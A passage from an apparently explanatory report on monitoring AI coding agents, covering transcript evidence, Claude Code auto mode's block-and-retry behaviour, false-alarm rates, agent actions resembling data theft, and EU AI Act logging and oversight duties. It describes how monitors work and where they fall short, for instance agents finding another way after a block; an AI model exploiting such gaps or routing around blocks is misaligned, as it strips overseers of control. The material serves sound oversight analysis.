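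Agents' transcripts contain more evidence than most security logs, including the agents' stated reasons. Investigators can also run the same model again from the same point to see what it usually does, as Anthropic did after its break-ins, whereas a SOC can't make an intruder repeat an attack. However, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) warn in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government, that some oversight techniques depend on properties of current models that may not last. Readable reasoning could be one of those properties. They also warn that when many agents interact, the need for oversight can grow faster than people can intervene.

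False alarms can take much less human effort when the monitored system is an agent. An analyst has to investigate each false alarm, but when Claude Code's auto mode blocks a harmless action, the agent receives the reason and usually finds another way. Claude Code goes back to asking the user only after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session. This weakens Axelsson's objection to low precision as long as software handles most of the false alarms, but it doesn't help a team that has to read each flagged transcript.

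Agents also change more abruptly than employees do. Each new model requires new baselines, and people have to relearn how the agent behaves. Developers told Dhanorkar and colleagues that they relied on a sense of what their agent tended to get wrong, and some of that knowledge becomes outdated when the model changes.

An agent's ordinary work can look like an attack. Coding agents install software, read files that contain passwords and delete things, much like intruders who use a company's own tools. Anthropic found activity on its service that looked like data theft. It believes much of this activity came from tests, but often couldn't tell whether it did. The company that runs an agent can look up what task it was given, but an outside provider may see only the individual actions, as an outsourced SOC sees only the logs its customer shares.

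Nobody knows what fraction of agents' actions are dangerous. The 3% of requests that users refuse includes harmless ones they didn't want, and the 1% that Anthropic's monitor flags includes false alarms. With auto mode's early error rates, about two thirds of its blocks would be correct if one action in 100 were dangerous, but only about 2% would be correct if one in 10,000 were.

### What the EU AI Act requires

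The European Union's AI Act requires logging and human oversight for AI systems it classifies as high-risk, such as those that screen job applicants or assess people's credit. An agent that only writes ordinary software would usually not count as high-risk.

Article 12 of the Act requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. Under Articles 19 and 26, companies that provide these systems and organizations that use them must keep the logs they control for at least six months, unless other laws provide otherwise. Article 14 covers human oversight and, as Mitchell and colleagues summarize it, requires that overseers be able to watch for anomalies, interpret the system's output, stay alert to automation bias, and intervene or override the system. Organizations that use these systems must also assign oversight to people with the necessary competence,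 training and authority.

Mitchell and colleagues object that such rules barely address whether a person can realistically do what they require at every decision. An organization could appoint a trained overseer with a working stop button and still give her more actions than she can read.

Many of these duties were due to apply from August 2026. The Digital Omnibus, an EU amending law that entered into force on 27 July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices. The National Law Review reported the new dates in July 2026 in "EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force".

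Six months of logs may not be enough, because a security incident can take up to 18 months to discover, according to the US guidance that ASD's ACSC cites. A company that kept transcripts only for the minimum period might have deleted the evidence before anyone looked for it.
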